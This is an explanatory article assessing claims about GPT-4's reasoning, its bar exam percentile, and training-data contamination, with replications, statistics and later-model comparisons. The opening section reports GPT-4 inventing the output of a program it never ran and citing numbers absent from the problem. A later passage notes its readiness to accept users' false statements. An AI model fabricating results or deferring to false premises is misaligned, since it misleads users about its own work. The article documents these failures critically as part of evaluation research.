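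In another problem, Arkoudas listed eleven even numbers and asked how many subsets of them add up to 37. The answer is none, because even numbers can't have an odd sum. GPT-4 wrote a short program that would have given the right answer if run, but then made up an output of 4. When Arkoudas asked for the four subsets, it listed some that contained 9, 21, 27 and 35, none of which were among his numbers. After several corrections it offered three subsets that used only his numbers, but they added up to 36, 36 and 38.

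### From failing these problems to being unable to reason

Arkoudas's transcripts are good evidence that GPT-4 could produce confident, contradictory arguments about simple problems, but weaker evidence that it could not reason.

One difficulty is that he usually reported a single conversation for each problem. He acknowledged that GPT-4 might answer differently on another run, though in his experience the errors tended to recur. When he repeated a problem that involved counting 27 negation signs, the answers varied widely. A user of the discussion site Hacker News later tried a version of that problem in ten new conversations. GPT-4 answered 27 three times, 26 five times, and 24 and 25 once each. At that rate, a single conversation would have had a 30% chance of giving the right answer.

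Other users in the same discussion reran more of the problems. One of them, owenversteeg, tried six in ChatGPT and reported that GPT-4 got five right, including the blocks problem. Others reproduced some of the errors. One asked whether Boston is to the left or right of someone in South Dakota who is facing Texas, and got the wrong answer. Another changed the numbers in the multiplication problem and got a wrong product. These checks were informal, and the users may have had different versions of the model; Arkoudas had not named a snapshot. But they show that some of the failures were less stable than his conclusion required.

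GPT-4's answers could also change with the wording of the prompt. In one problem, Mable's heart rate is measured at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., and she dies at 11 p.m. The question is whether she was alive at noon. When Arkoudas posed it, GPT-4 answered that it could not be certain. A Hacker News user got a similar answer, then added an instruction describing the model as good at reasoning. GPT-4 then answered that one could reasonably assume she was alive.

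Some of Arkoudas's prompts also asked for the impossible. He told GPT-4 to find a case in which P implies Q, P is true of some object and Q is false of it. A good reasoner should say that no such case exists. OpenAI had already admitted that GPT-4 was too ready to accept false statements from users, which may partly explain why it tried to comply. Arkoudas also treated repeated mistakes as a sign of deep confusion, but he mostly corrected GPT-4 within the same conversation, where its earlier wrong answers were part of the text it was continuing. New conversations would have been a better test of whether it kept making the same mistake.

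Arkoudas also didn't test people on his problems. This matters most for his version of the Wason selection task, a classic psychology puzzle. As owenversteeg pointed out, fewer than 10% of the university students in the original study solved it. In Arkoudas's version, seven cards, each with a number on one side and a color on the other, show 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a multiple of 4 has yellow on its other side. The answer is 16, red and green, since only a multiple of 4 paired with another color would break the rule. GPT-4 chose 16, yellow, 50 and 30.

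Arkoudas anticipated the objection that people also reason badly. He agreed that untrained people often do, but wrote that a person who made these mistakes, and kept making them under questioning, would lack basic concepts such as entailment. Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, broadly agreed with him, based on a few experiments by its author. One reader replied that the free version of ChatGPT handled hard biology problems about as well as her B students, who she suspected were also relying on word association.

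He expected the charge of cherry-picking as well. A buyer who finds a flat tire on a car, he wrote, need not be impressed that the other three are fine. Whether this is a good reply depends on which claim he is rejecting, and he rejected two:

- **GPT-4 is reliable enough to use as a component in science, medicine or engineering.** A few bad failures on easy problems are enough to refute this. His flat tire is a fair comparison, and his evidence is strong.
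- **GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person.** Average people fail some easy problems too, so refuting this takes a comparison of how often each fails on a fair sample. Arkoudas had neither a human group nor a fair sample, and he did not report how many problems he had tried in all.

Hand-picked examples of a model's failures can go out of date quickly. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 could solve 15 problems that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to show GPT-3's weaknesses.

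### Competence and performance

Arkoudas's argument depends on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Arkoudas argued that GPT-4's mistakes were not slips in performance like this one, because it repeated them after correction and contradicted itself within a paragraph.

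That inference is fairly safe with people, who can usually apply a concept they can explain, but less safe with GPT-4. In one problem, Arkoudas asked it to color the points of a graph so that no two joined points shared a color. GPT-4 wrongly described his six-point graph as complete, meaning that every point is joined to every other, and then colored it with two colors. Yet when asked about complete graphs, it correctly stated that one with n points needs n colors. Arkoudas took this to mean that GPT-4 had memorized facts about graphs without understanding them. It could also mean that GPT-4 had the knowledge but applied it unreliably, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

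A fairer test would use new problems that the researcher doesn't pick by hand, word each one in several ways, run a named snapshot many times, and give people the same problems. It would also check the derivation as well as the answer. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed a method that meets some of these requirements. A program generates problems that all depend on one rule, makes them larger while keeping the rule the same, and rewrites each one without changing its answer. If Cₖ is 1 when the model answers wording k correctly and 0 when it doesn't, competence on a problem requires

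C₀ = C₁ = … = C_K = 1

The model has to be right on every wording of a problem. To be competent in the rule as a whole, it has to do this for every problem in the family, at every size.

Jiang and Zhai tested this with problems about people standing in a line. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem rewords some of the statements without changing their meaning ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list again. The results below are for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4, with 200 pairs of problems at each size.

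| People in line | Both wordings right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| 1,024 | 56.8% | 10.5% | 32.7% | 73.1% |

With 1,024 people in line, accuracy averaged 73.1%, but the wording decided the outcome for almost a third of the pairs. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording, averaged over all sizes, from 93.1% to 70.9%. The model answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions, although the correct answer was "yes" for only half.

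The condition is too strict if taken literally. A person who read 1,023 shuffled statements would also make mistakes, and Chomsky would attribute them to performance. People can fail the rewording requirement too. Most people who get Wason's card task wrong choose correctly when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol, although psychologists disagree about whether that is the same problem. The method is more useful for showing where a model becomes unreliable than for deciding whether it can reason.

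Jiang and Zhai acknowledged that a finite test can reveal failures but can't prove general competence, and that a failure doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. A right answer also doesn't show that the model followed the whole chain, because Amy is known to be at one end of the line and the single statement that she is in front of Bob is enough to place her first. The test accepts a plain "yes" or "no", so it doesn't check the derivation, which Arkoudas cared about most.

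### What later models did to the general claim

Other writers went further than Arkoudas and argued that language models in general cannot reason. An article in Communications of the ACM compared them to "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is a simple program that predicts the next word from the few before it. If the comparison were right, larger models would still only imitate arguments they had seen.

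Later models gradually made this harder to maintain. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* (2024) reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had solved every text-based reasoning puzzle its author had used against earlier models. Ernest Davis's *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024) reported a more mixed result. It used 105 problems that Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written in 2023 and tried on GPT-4 with tools for calculation and running code. On the same problems, o1-preview did significantly better but was still far from perfect, especially when they involved spatial reasoning.

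Models continued to fail at easy tasks. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested o1, o3 and other reasoning models on tasks such as counting characters and words. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that even reasoning models could not reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training. By then people disagreed more about how reliably models reasoned than about whether they could reason at all.

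AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP settled the more general question in 2026. Anthropic and then OpenAI released them on 23 November, and Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show that no polynomial in the table's size limits the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent.

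Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the earlier ones. Aaronson also described a new algorithm that finds the set of links with the shortest total length that connects a network. It makes no random choices, and the number of steps it takes is proportional to the network's size. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published it, credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and said that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

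The VP ≠ VNP proofs meet the definition of reasoning that Arkoudas gave in 2023, because they derive a conclusion from premises and readers can inspect the derivation. The models can't have copied the proofs from their training data, since nobody had solved the problem before. The proofs can't be lucky guesses either, because a guess doesn't come with a long chain of valid steps. Arkoudas had suggested that models might one day write their arguments in a formal language for a program to check.

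Arkoudas distinguished between how a system produces solutions and which solutions it produces, and accepted that one could judge a system by the solutions. By that standard, models' proofs can count as evidence of reasoning, though the models may not arrive at them the way people do. New models still make elementary mistakes. Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-5.4, using a high level of reasoning effort, was right about the order of 2,048 people 94% of the time with one wording and 65% with another. This is a good reason not to call such models reliable, but one clear example of reasoning is still enough to refute the claim that no language model can reason.

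None of this shows that GPT-4 could reason. The models that wrote the proofs came more than three years later, after much more development. GPT-4 might have had a weaker form of the same ability, or the ability might have appeared only with later training. The proofs do remove one argument against GPT-4, that it could not have reasoned because no language model can. Any case for or against it has to come from tests of GPT-4 itself, and outside researchers can no longer run new ones because OpenAI has withdrawn the 2023 snapshots.

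## Comparison with human test-takers and the bar exam

OpenAI's best-known claim about GPT-4 was that it passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The score, 298 out of 400, is fairly credible, although the essay half is uncertain. The top-10% ranking is much less credible, because it matches a chart for a sitting in which most candidates had probably failed the exam before. GPT-4 probably scored somewhat above the average for people taking the exam for the first time. Even a fair ranking would not show whether an exam written for people measures the same ability in a language model.

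### Why the comparison group matters

A percentile depends on the comparison group, and the bar exam draws two different groups each year. American states hold the exam in July, soon after law students graduate, and again in February, when many candidates are retaking it after failing in July.

Alabama's figures in The Bar Examiner's *2025 First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters from ABA-Approved Law Schools* (2026) show how much a percentile can depend on who else takes the exam. In February 2025, 54 of the 108 candidates were repeating the exam, and half of all candidates passed. In July, 57 of 367 were repeating it, and 77% passed overall. Someone who scored exactly the passing mark would therefore have been at the 50th percentile in February but about the 23rd in July.

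### How the researchers ran the exam

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of GPT-4 on all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use.

| Part | Content | Points available | GPT-4's result | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions | 200 | 75.7% right | 157 |
| Essays | 6 questions on points of law | 120 | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 |
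| Performance test | 2 practical writing tasks | 80 | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 |
| Total | | 400 | | 297 |

OpenAI's total of 298 includes one more point for multiple choice. States set their passing marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 passed everywhere.

The multiple-choice questions came from a full-length practice exam sold by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the real one. Unlike OpenAI's other multiple-choice tests, this one had no solved examples in the prompt. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rank its three best answers to each question, sometimes with a justification. They tried three temperature settings, ran each combination three times and averaged the results. ChatGPT got 49.2% right on the same questions, and students averaged about 68%.

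For the written parts, the researchers used the July 2022 questions and gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates get all the subquestions together and have to divide their time and attention among them. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on a score for each answer.

Two of the four researchers worked for Casetext, which had an interest in a good result because its product CoCounsel ran on GPT-4. However, the researchers published the model's answers and their grades so that readers could judge for themselves.

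### Where "90th percentile" came from

OpenAI's technical report didn't explain how it had calculated the bar exam percentile. It said its percentiles came from official score distributions, but none of the sources it listed covered the Uniform Bar Exam. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam.

The 90th-percentile figure probably comes from a footnote in the March 2023 draft of Katz and colleagues' paper, which said that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a percentile chart from a recent exam. Illinois used to publish such charts for its bar exam, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

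Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged this comparison in a draft posted two months later. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2023), he pointed out that most February candidates are repeating the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were taking it for the first time. The published version, Martínez (2024), gives these estimates for GPT-4:

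| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 45th or 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

The February and July rows come from Illinois charts. Martínez had to estimate the other two because no charts exist for those groups.

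### Calculating the percentile

Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve defined entirely by its mean (μ) and its standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely the scores spread.

NCBE published a mean score of 143.8 for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part. Examiners scale the written scores to have about the same mean and spread as the multiple-choice scores, so Martínez doubled 143.8 to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

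He inferred the standard deviation from New York's passing score and pass rate. If x is the passing score, and z is the number of standard deviations between it and the mean, then

σ = (x − μ) / z

New York's passing score is 266. A first-time pass rate of 74% reproduces Martínez's result, so the example below uses that rate. It means that 26% of first-time candidates score below 266, and on a normal curve the lowest 26% lie below z = −0.643:

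σ = (266 − 287.6) / (−0.643) ≈ 33.6

GPT-4's score of 298 is then about a third of a standard deviation above the mean:

z = (298 − 287.6) / 33.6 ≈ 0.31

About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. The estimate combines a national mean with one state's pass rate, but this has little effect on the result. GPT-4's score is so close to the mean that any standard deviation from 30 to 38 would put it between the 61st and 64th percentiles.

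To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common passing mark. With the numbers above, that is 30% of first-time candidates. The share of the remainder who scored below 298 is

(0.62 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.46

Martínez's article gives two figures for this group, the 45th percentile in the results section and the 48th in the abstract and discussion. The calculation here is closer to the 45th. The 48th may be left over from an earlier draft, in which he estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data. By either figure, GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of the people who passed.

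The 15th percentile for writing is less certain. Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But a candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong multiple-choice score, as GPT-4 did. Some people who passed must have scored below 135 on the written half, so GPT-4's true percentile among everyone who passed was probably a little higher.

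### Repeating the multiple-choice part

Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score. Across 50 runs of the same test, with five temperature settings and the two original prompts, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

Larger changes to the prompt did matter. Martínez compared a bare request to answer the question with a detailed prompt that included several solved examples:

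| Prompt | Accuracy | Scaled score (out of 200) | Percentile among first-time candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 70.9% | about 150 | 64th |
| Detailed, with solved examples | 79.5% | about 164 | 87th |

Changing only the prompt moved GPT-4's result on the same questions by 23 percentile points. Many human scores lie in this range, so a modest change in accuracy makes a large difference in rank. If GPT-4 had kept its original marks for writing, the better prompt would have raised its total to about 304, or roughly the 69th percentile of first-time candidates, which is still below the top 10%.

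### Problems with the essay grades

The written half of the score is much less certain. Bar examiners train their graders and give them a detailed point sheet for each question. Before grading starts, they also mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare their marks until they are consistent.

Katz and colleagues reported no official point sheet and no training in bar exam grading. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, which real candidates had written. Maryland's examiners describe these as successful answers that are neither average nor necessarily perfect, but they don't say what scores the answers received, so it is hard to know what score a similar answer from GPT-4 should get. The two graders also knew that they were grading a model.

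Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They said they graded conservatively, and that others who saw samples of the answers gave them the same or higher scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't replace blind grading of all the answers alongside human ones.

The conversion from grades to points adds more uncertainty. It was apparently proportional, since a grade of 4.2 is 70% of 6, and GPT-4's 84 and 56 points are 70% of the points available. Real examiners would have scaled the grades against those of other candidates. Proportional conversion seems reasonable near the passing mark, because a grade of 4, usually a pass, converts to 133 of the 200 points for writing, about half of a passing total. It is less reliable for estimating a precise percentile.

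The evidence that GPT-4 passed is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rank, because small grading errors would change the rank. If the written score were 9 points too high, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on writing, by Martínez's estimate, and to about the 52nd on the whole exam, but it would still have passed. The total would fall below 270 only if the graders had scored the writing more than 28 points too high, which means that the average grade should have been below about 3.4 instead of 4.2.

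### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023). They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic. They suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic, so GPT-4 would rank higher among more recent candidates.

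Neither reason addresses Martínez's main objection, that February candidates are weaker than July ones. The pandemic is also unlikely to explain the gap. For 298 to reach the 90th percentile of first-time candidates, their mean would have to be about 255 instead of 287.6. Recent changes have been far smaller. The national mean on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*. A fall of that size in both halves of the exam would lower the mean total by 3.4 points.

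Katz and Bommarito also promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. Its abstract states that GPT-4 scored well above the passing mark but gives no percentile. Tech Brew (2024) reported that OpenAI declined to comment on Martínez's findings.

The best comparison group depends on the claim. July candidates are a reasonable choice for a claim about "test-takers", and first-time candidates for one about new law graduates. A comparison with practicing lawyers should leave out people who failed. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* confused two of these groups when it reported that GPT-4 ranked in the 15th percentile on essays among first-time candidates. That figure applied only to candidates who had passed.

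A high rank on the bar exam is also weaker evidence of ability than a high rank on the LSAT, where a better score can get someone into a better law school. Most bar candidates only need to pass. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compared them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and have little reason to train for a faster time. Some of the people GPT-4 beat could probably have scored higher if they had needed to.

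### Whether the exam measures the same thing in a model

A bar exam is useful because people who can answer its questions can usually do other things a new lawyer needs to do. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test that is valid for people may not be valid for a model, because a model may have one skill without the others that usually accompany it in people.

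Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, crediting the linguist Emily Bender with the point about construct validity. They argued that a model has read so many similar questions that it can answer a new one with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. They also noted that professional exams emphasize subject knowledge, which models are best at, over practical skills that are harder to test, and that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day.

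The objection applies even if GPT-4 had never seen the exact questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the bar exam was probably new to it (see *Whether the model had seen the questions* for the evidence on leaks). Martínez similarly argued that GPT-4 had absorbed so much legal text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam, while people take it without books.

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) criticized the World Economic Forum for inferring from benchmark results that language models had overtaken people at various cognitive tasks. It explains that this follows only if the benchmark is a representative sample of how models do on the whole task.

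GPT-4's results by subject give the objection some support, because its strengths differed from those of students:

| Subject | GPT-4 | Student average |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 88.1% | 70% |
| Evidence | 85.2% | 65% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 71% |
| Real property | 79.7% | 65% |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 72% |
| Torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) | 64.9% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 59% |

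Torts was one of the easier subjects for students but GPT-4's second-worst. On about 15% of the torts questions, GPT-4 ranked the correct answer last of the four. There were fewer than 30 questions per subject, so some of this may be chance. But if the exam measured one general legal ability in the same way for students and GPT-4, the subjects that were hard for students would tend to be hard for GPT-4 too.

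The performance test offers the best evidence that GPT-4 did more than recall memorized law, because the test depends very little on it. Candidates get a file of facts and a small library of legal materials from an invented state, and must write a document such as a memo. The instructions warn them not to assume that a case that looks familiar is the same as the one they remember. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to struggle with this test, but it scored about as well as it did on the essays.

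One task was about a marriage with ties to two invented states, Franklin and Columbia. GPT-4 correctly identified Columbia's law as governing whether a court could annul the marriage, and gave reasonable arguments from the materials. It also correctly concluded that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but could not divide property outside the state, because the court had no authority over the wife, who lived elsewhere. ChatGPT got both points wrong. These answers are hard to explain as recall of legal facts, since GPT-4 had to find the relevant rule in the materials and apply it to the people in the file.

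This reply is also limited because it rests on only two tasks, which the researchers graded themselves. They had also split each task into separate questions, so GPT-4 didn't have to plan the whole document, which human test-takers must do. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply supplied rules to a long set of facts at least some of the time, but not that it could manage a client's case.

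Katz said, as quoted by Wilkins in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, that he didn't much care about the bar exam itself. He valued it as a sample of tasks that lawyers do. On that view, an exam answer itself counts as legal work, whether or not it predicts anything else. This is a fair but narrow defense of the score. His university's press release, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), went well beyond it by saying that the result proved AI could do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. That conclusion needs evidence from tests of those tasks, not just a bar exam percentile.

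### Later models on legal exams

Later models have outscored GPT-4 on bar exam questions. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 multiple-choice questions. Each missed between 13 and 23, for scores of about 89% to 94%, compared with 75.7% for GPT-4. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, so it had no obvious reason to overstate their scores. However, its questions may not have been the ones GPT-4 answered.

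Results from other countries point the same way:

- **Brazil:** In *LegalScore* (2025), GPT-4o averaged about 66 right answers out of 80 across ten sittings of the national bar exam, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 44.
- **Greece:** In *GreekBarBench* (2025), which uses written answers, OpenAI's o1 scored 7.77, level with the average human expert at 7.78. GPT-4.1 scored 8.32 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.4.
- **India:** *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scorers on four multiple-choice exams for law schools and judicial posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on all four.

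The Indian comparison avoids the problem with GPT-4's percentile, because a model that outscores the top scorer has outscored everyone who sat the exam. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, since the exams were designed for people.

Law professors at the University of Maryland compared models with their own students more directly by grading both on the same curve. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's answers would have earned grades from B+ to D, while o3 got three A+s and nothing below a B in spring 2025. GPT-4 Turbo's grades fit Martínez's view that GPT-4's legal writing was weaker than its bar exam percentile suggested, although GPT-4 Turbo was a later model and the exams were different.

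The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which earned grades from A+ to B+. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), they saw no clear improvement over o3 and suggested that progress on law exams might be leveling off, but cautioned that the small sample might explain the result. The grading scale might also explain it, because a model that already gets several A+s has little room to raise its grades even if its answers improve.

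Future American bar exam scores will be harder to compare with GPT-4's 298. The NextGen exam uses a scale of 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* warns against comparing NextGen scores with those from the old 400-point exam.

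## Whether the model had seen the questions

A high exam score is evidence of reasoning only if the model had to work out the answers. GPT-4 may have recalled some of them instead, because its training data came partly from the internet, where many exam questions are posted with their solutions. OpenAI searched the training data for the exam questions and concluded that contamination had very little effect on the scores. Outside researchers could test only the model, not search its training data. They found strong signs that it had memorized old programming problems, but no sign that memory of the test questions explains its score on grade-school math.

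### Degrees of contamination

Training data can overlap with a test to different degrees:

- It may contain an exact copy of a question, with or without the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of each from MMLU. One page in the training data of Meta's Llama models had a question together with its answer, while another had only the question.
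- It may contain a paraphrase or a translation, which a search for the exact wording will miss.
- It may contain the text that the question is about, such as a poem quoted in a literature exam. Some human candidates will have read the poem too.
- It may contain other problems of the same type. This is closer to studying than to cheating, and many people wouldn't call it contamination, but it can also raise a score.

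*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on masked or distorted test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean material from the same field. But a model may retain nothing useful from a question in its training data, so finding a question there doesn't show that the model remembered it.

### How OpenAI searched for the questions

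OpenAI used the same procedure for every exam:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the question and from the training data, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from the question. If the question is shorter than that, use all of it.
3. Flag the question as contaminated if any of the three strings appears in the training data.
4. Score the exam again without the flagged questions, and report the lower of the two scores.

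This search is good at finding copies with small changes. Suppose a copy of a 400-character question differs in one seven-letter word near the middle. The search misses the copy only if all three random strings include that word. Each has about a 16% chance of including it, so the chance of a miss is about 0.4%. But the search will always miss a copy reworded so that every stretch of 50 characters contains a change.

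OpenAI acknowledged that the search could miss altered copies of questions and could wrongly flag others. The search covered only the question and any accompanying text, not the answer, and sometimes left out the multiple-choice options. The model may therefore not have seen the answer to a flagged question. OpenAI did not check the post-training data, which it thought was unlikely to contain any particular question because the dataset was small.

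The share of flagged questions was zero for the bar exam, Codeforces and Leetcode, 39% for the LSAT, 73% for AP US History and 100% for the GRE essays. For most of the machine benchmarks, OpenAI estimated the share from a random sample of 1,000 questions. The estimates were about 0.6% for MMLU, 1% for GSM-8K and 21% for DROP. The share was 25% for HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks.

The search also found that OpenAI had accidentally mixed part of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, into the training data, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results. Every BIG-bench file contains a marker to help developers exclude it from training, as Roberts, Thakur and colleagues noted in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). Exam questions without such a marker are harder to exclude, so they could also get in by accident.

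### What the flagged questions show

If GPT-4 had relied on memory, it should have done better on the flagged questions than on the clean ones. The standard error (SE) of the gap between two percentages shows how much of it could be due to chance:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers among the flagged and clean questions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. For the LSAT, this gives

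SE = √[(0.641 × 0.359)/39 + (0.836 × 0.164)/61] ≈ 0.090

or 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap. The table applies the same calculation to the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature and to the self-assessment questions for doctors, the largest set that OpenAI used.

| Test | Flagged questions right | Clean questions right | Gap (flagged minus clean) | 95% interval |
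|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 51 of 61 (83.6%) | −19.5 points | −37 to −2 |
| AP English Literature | 34 of 45 (75.6%) | 6 of 10 (60.0%) | +15.6 points | −17 to +48 |
| Medical self-assessment | 146 of 200 (73.0%) | 661 of 880 (75.1%) | −2.1 points | −9 to +5 |

The LSAT result is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 owed its score to leaked questions, since it did worse on those. But having seen a question could still have helped, because the flagged questions may have been harder. If GPT-4 would have got half of them right without having seen them, then memory added 14 points. The interval is also probably too narrow. Several LSAT questions can share one passage, so a match with the passage could have flagged them all together, and they would not be independent.

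GPT-4 got 84% of the clean questions right, which OpenAI converted to an LSAT score of 169, at about the 97th percentile. The published score was lower, at 163, so leaked questions can't have raised it unless the search missed many of them.

The AP English Literature result shows almost nothing, because the interval allows for a large benefit from contamination, no benefit or even some harm. One more right answer among the ten clean questions would have cut the gap from 16 points to 6. The exam is also built around literary passages, so many of the flags may be for a published work and not for a leaked question. Seeing an essay question is of little use to a model that hasn't also seen a good answer. OpenAI flagged all three of the exam's essay questions, and GPT-4 earned only 39% of the points on them.

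The medical questions are the best test of the three because there are so many of them. If the flagged and clean questions were equally hard, the results make a benefit of more than about 5 points unlikely.

Across all the exams, 34 sections had both flagged and clean questions. GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions in 17 sections, better on the clean ones in 16, and equally well on both in one. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that contamination made little difference overall. However, many of the sections had only a few flagged questions, and all the results depend on a search that could miss reworded copies.

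The "Degradation" column in OpenAI's table makes the gaps look smaller than they are. According to the caption, it is the clean score minus the flagged score, which would be 19.5 points for the LSAT. The column instead gives 10%, the percentage by which the overall score rises when the flagged questions are removed.

### Programming problems from before and after the cutoff

Outside researchers can't search GPT-4's training data, but they can compare its results on problems published before and after the training cutoff. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, made this comparison in the month GPT-4 came out. He used 20 of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If it had been equally likely to solve old and new problems, the chance that all ten it solved would be old was about 1 in 185,000.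 Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the sample was small and the recent problems might have been harder.

Roberts and colleagues ran a much larger test with gpt-4-0314, using 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. GPT-4 wrote one program for each problem, and the researchers measured the share of test cases each program passed. They also counted mentions of each problem in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Wide copying makes a problem more likely to be in the training data, but only if it happened before the cutoff.

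The results fit this prediction. Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions went with a 4.5% rise in the odds of passing a test case (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). After the cutoff there was no association (the 95% interval ran from a 1.4% fall to a 1.4% rise). The analysis adjusted for each problem's official difficulty rating. If popular problems were easier in some way that the rating missed, the association should have appeared after the cutoff too.

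The effect was small, though. If the logarithm is the natural one, a problem with about 150 times as many mentions as another would have a pass rate of about 24% instead of 20%. This doesn't measure how much GPT-4 gained from memory overall, since it may also have memorized problems that few people had copied. The expected link with popularity was missing from another test, in which Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a problem from its number and it did no better on the widely copied ones.

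GPT-4 also passed more test cases on easy new problems than on hard new ones, as human programmers would. Recall can't produce that pattern on problems the model had never seen, so GPT-4 must have had some programming skill.

The same study found a stronger sign that GPT-4 remembered answers on Project Euler, a site with math problems that people usually solve by writing a program. Asked for only the final answer, without a program, GPT-4 solved some of the 765 older problems but none of the 72 newer ones. The odds of a right answer on an older problem rose by 48% for each unit of the same measure of popularity. On all but the simplest problems, a model seems unlikely to produce the right number without running a program or remembering the answer. Roberts and colleagues cautioned that an unknown factor could have affected both GPT-4's exposure to the problems and its performance.

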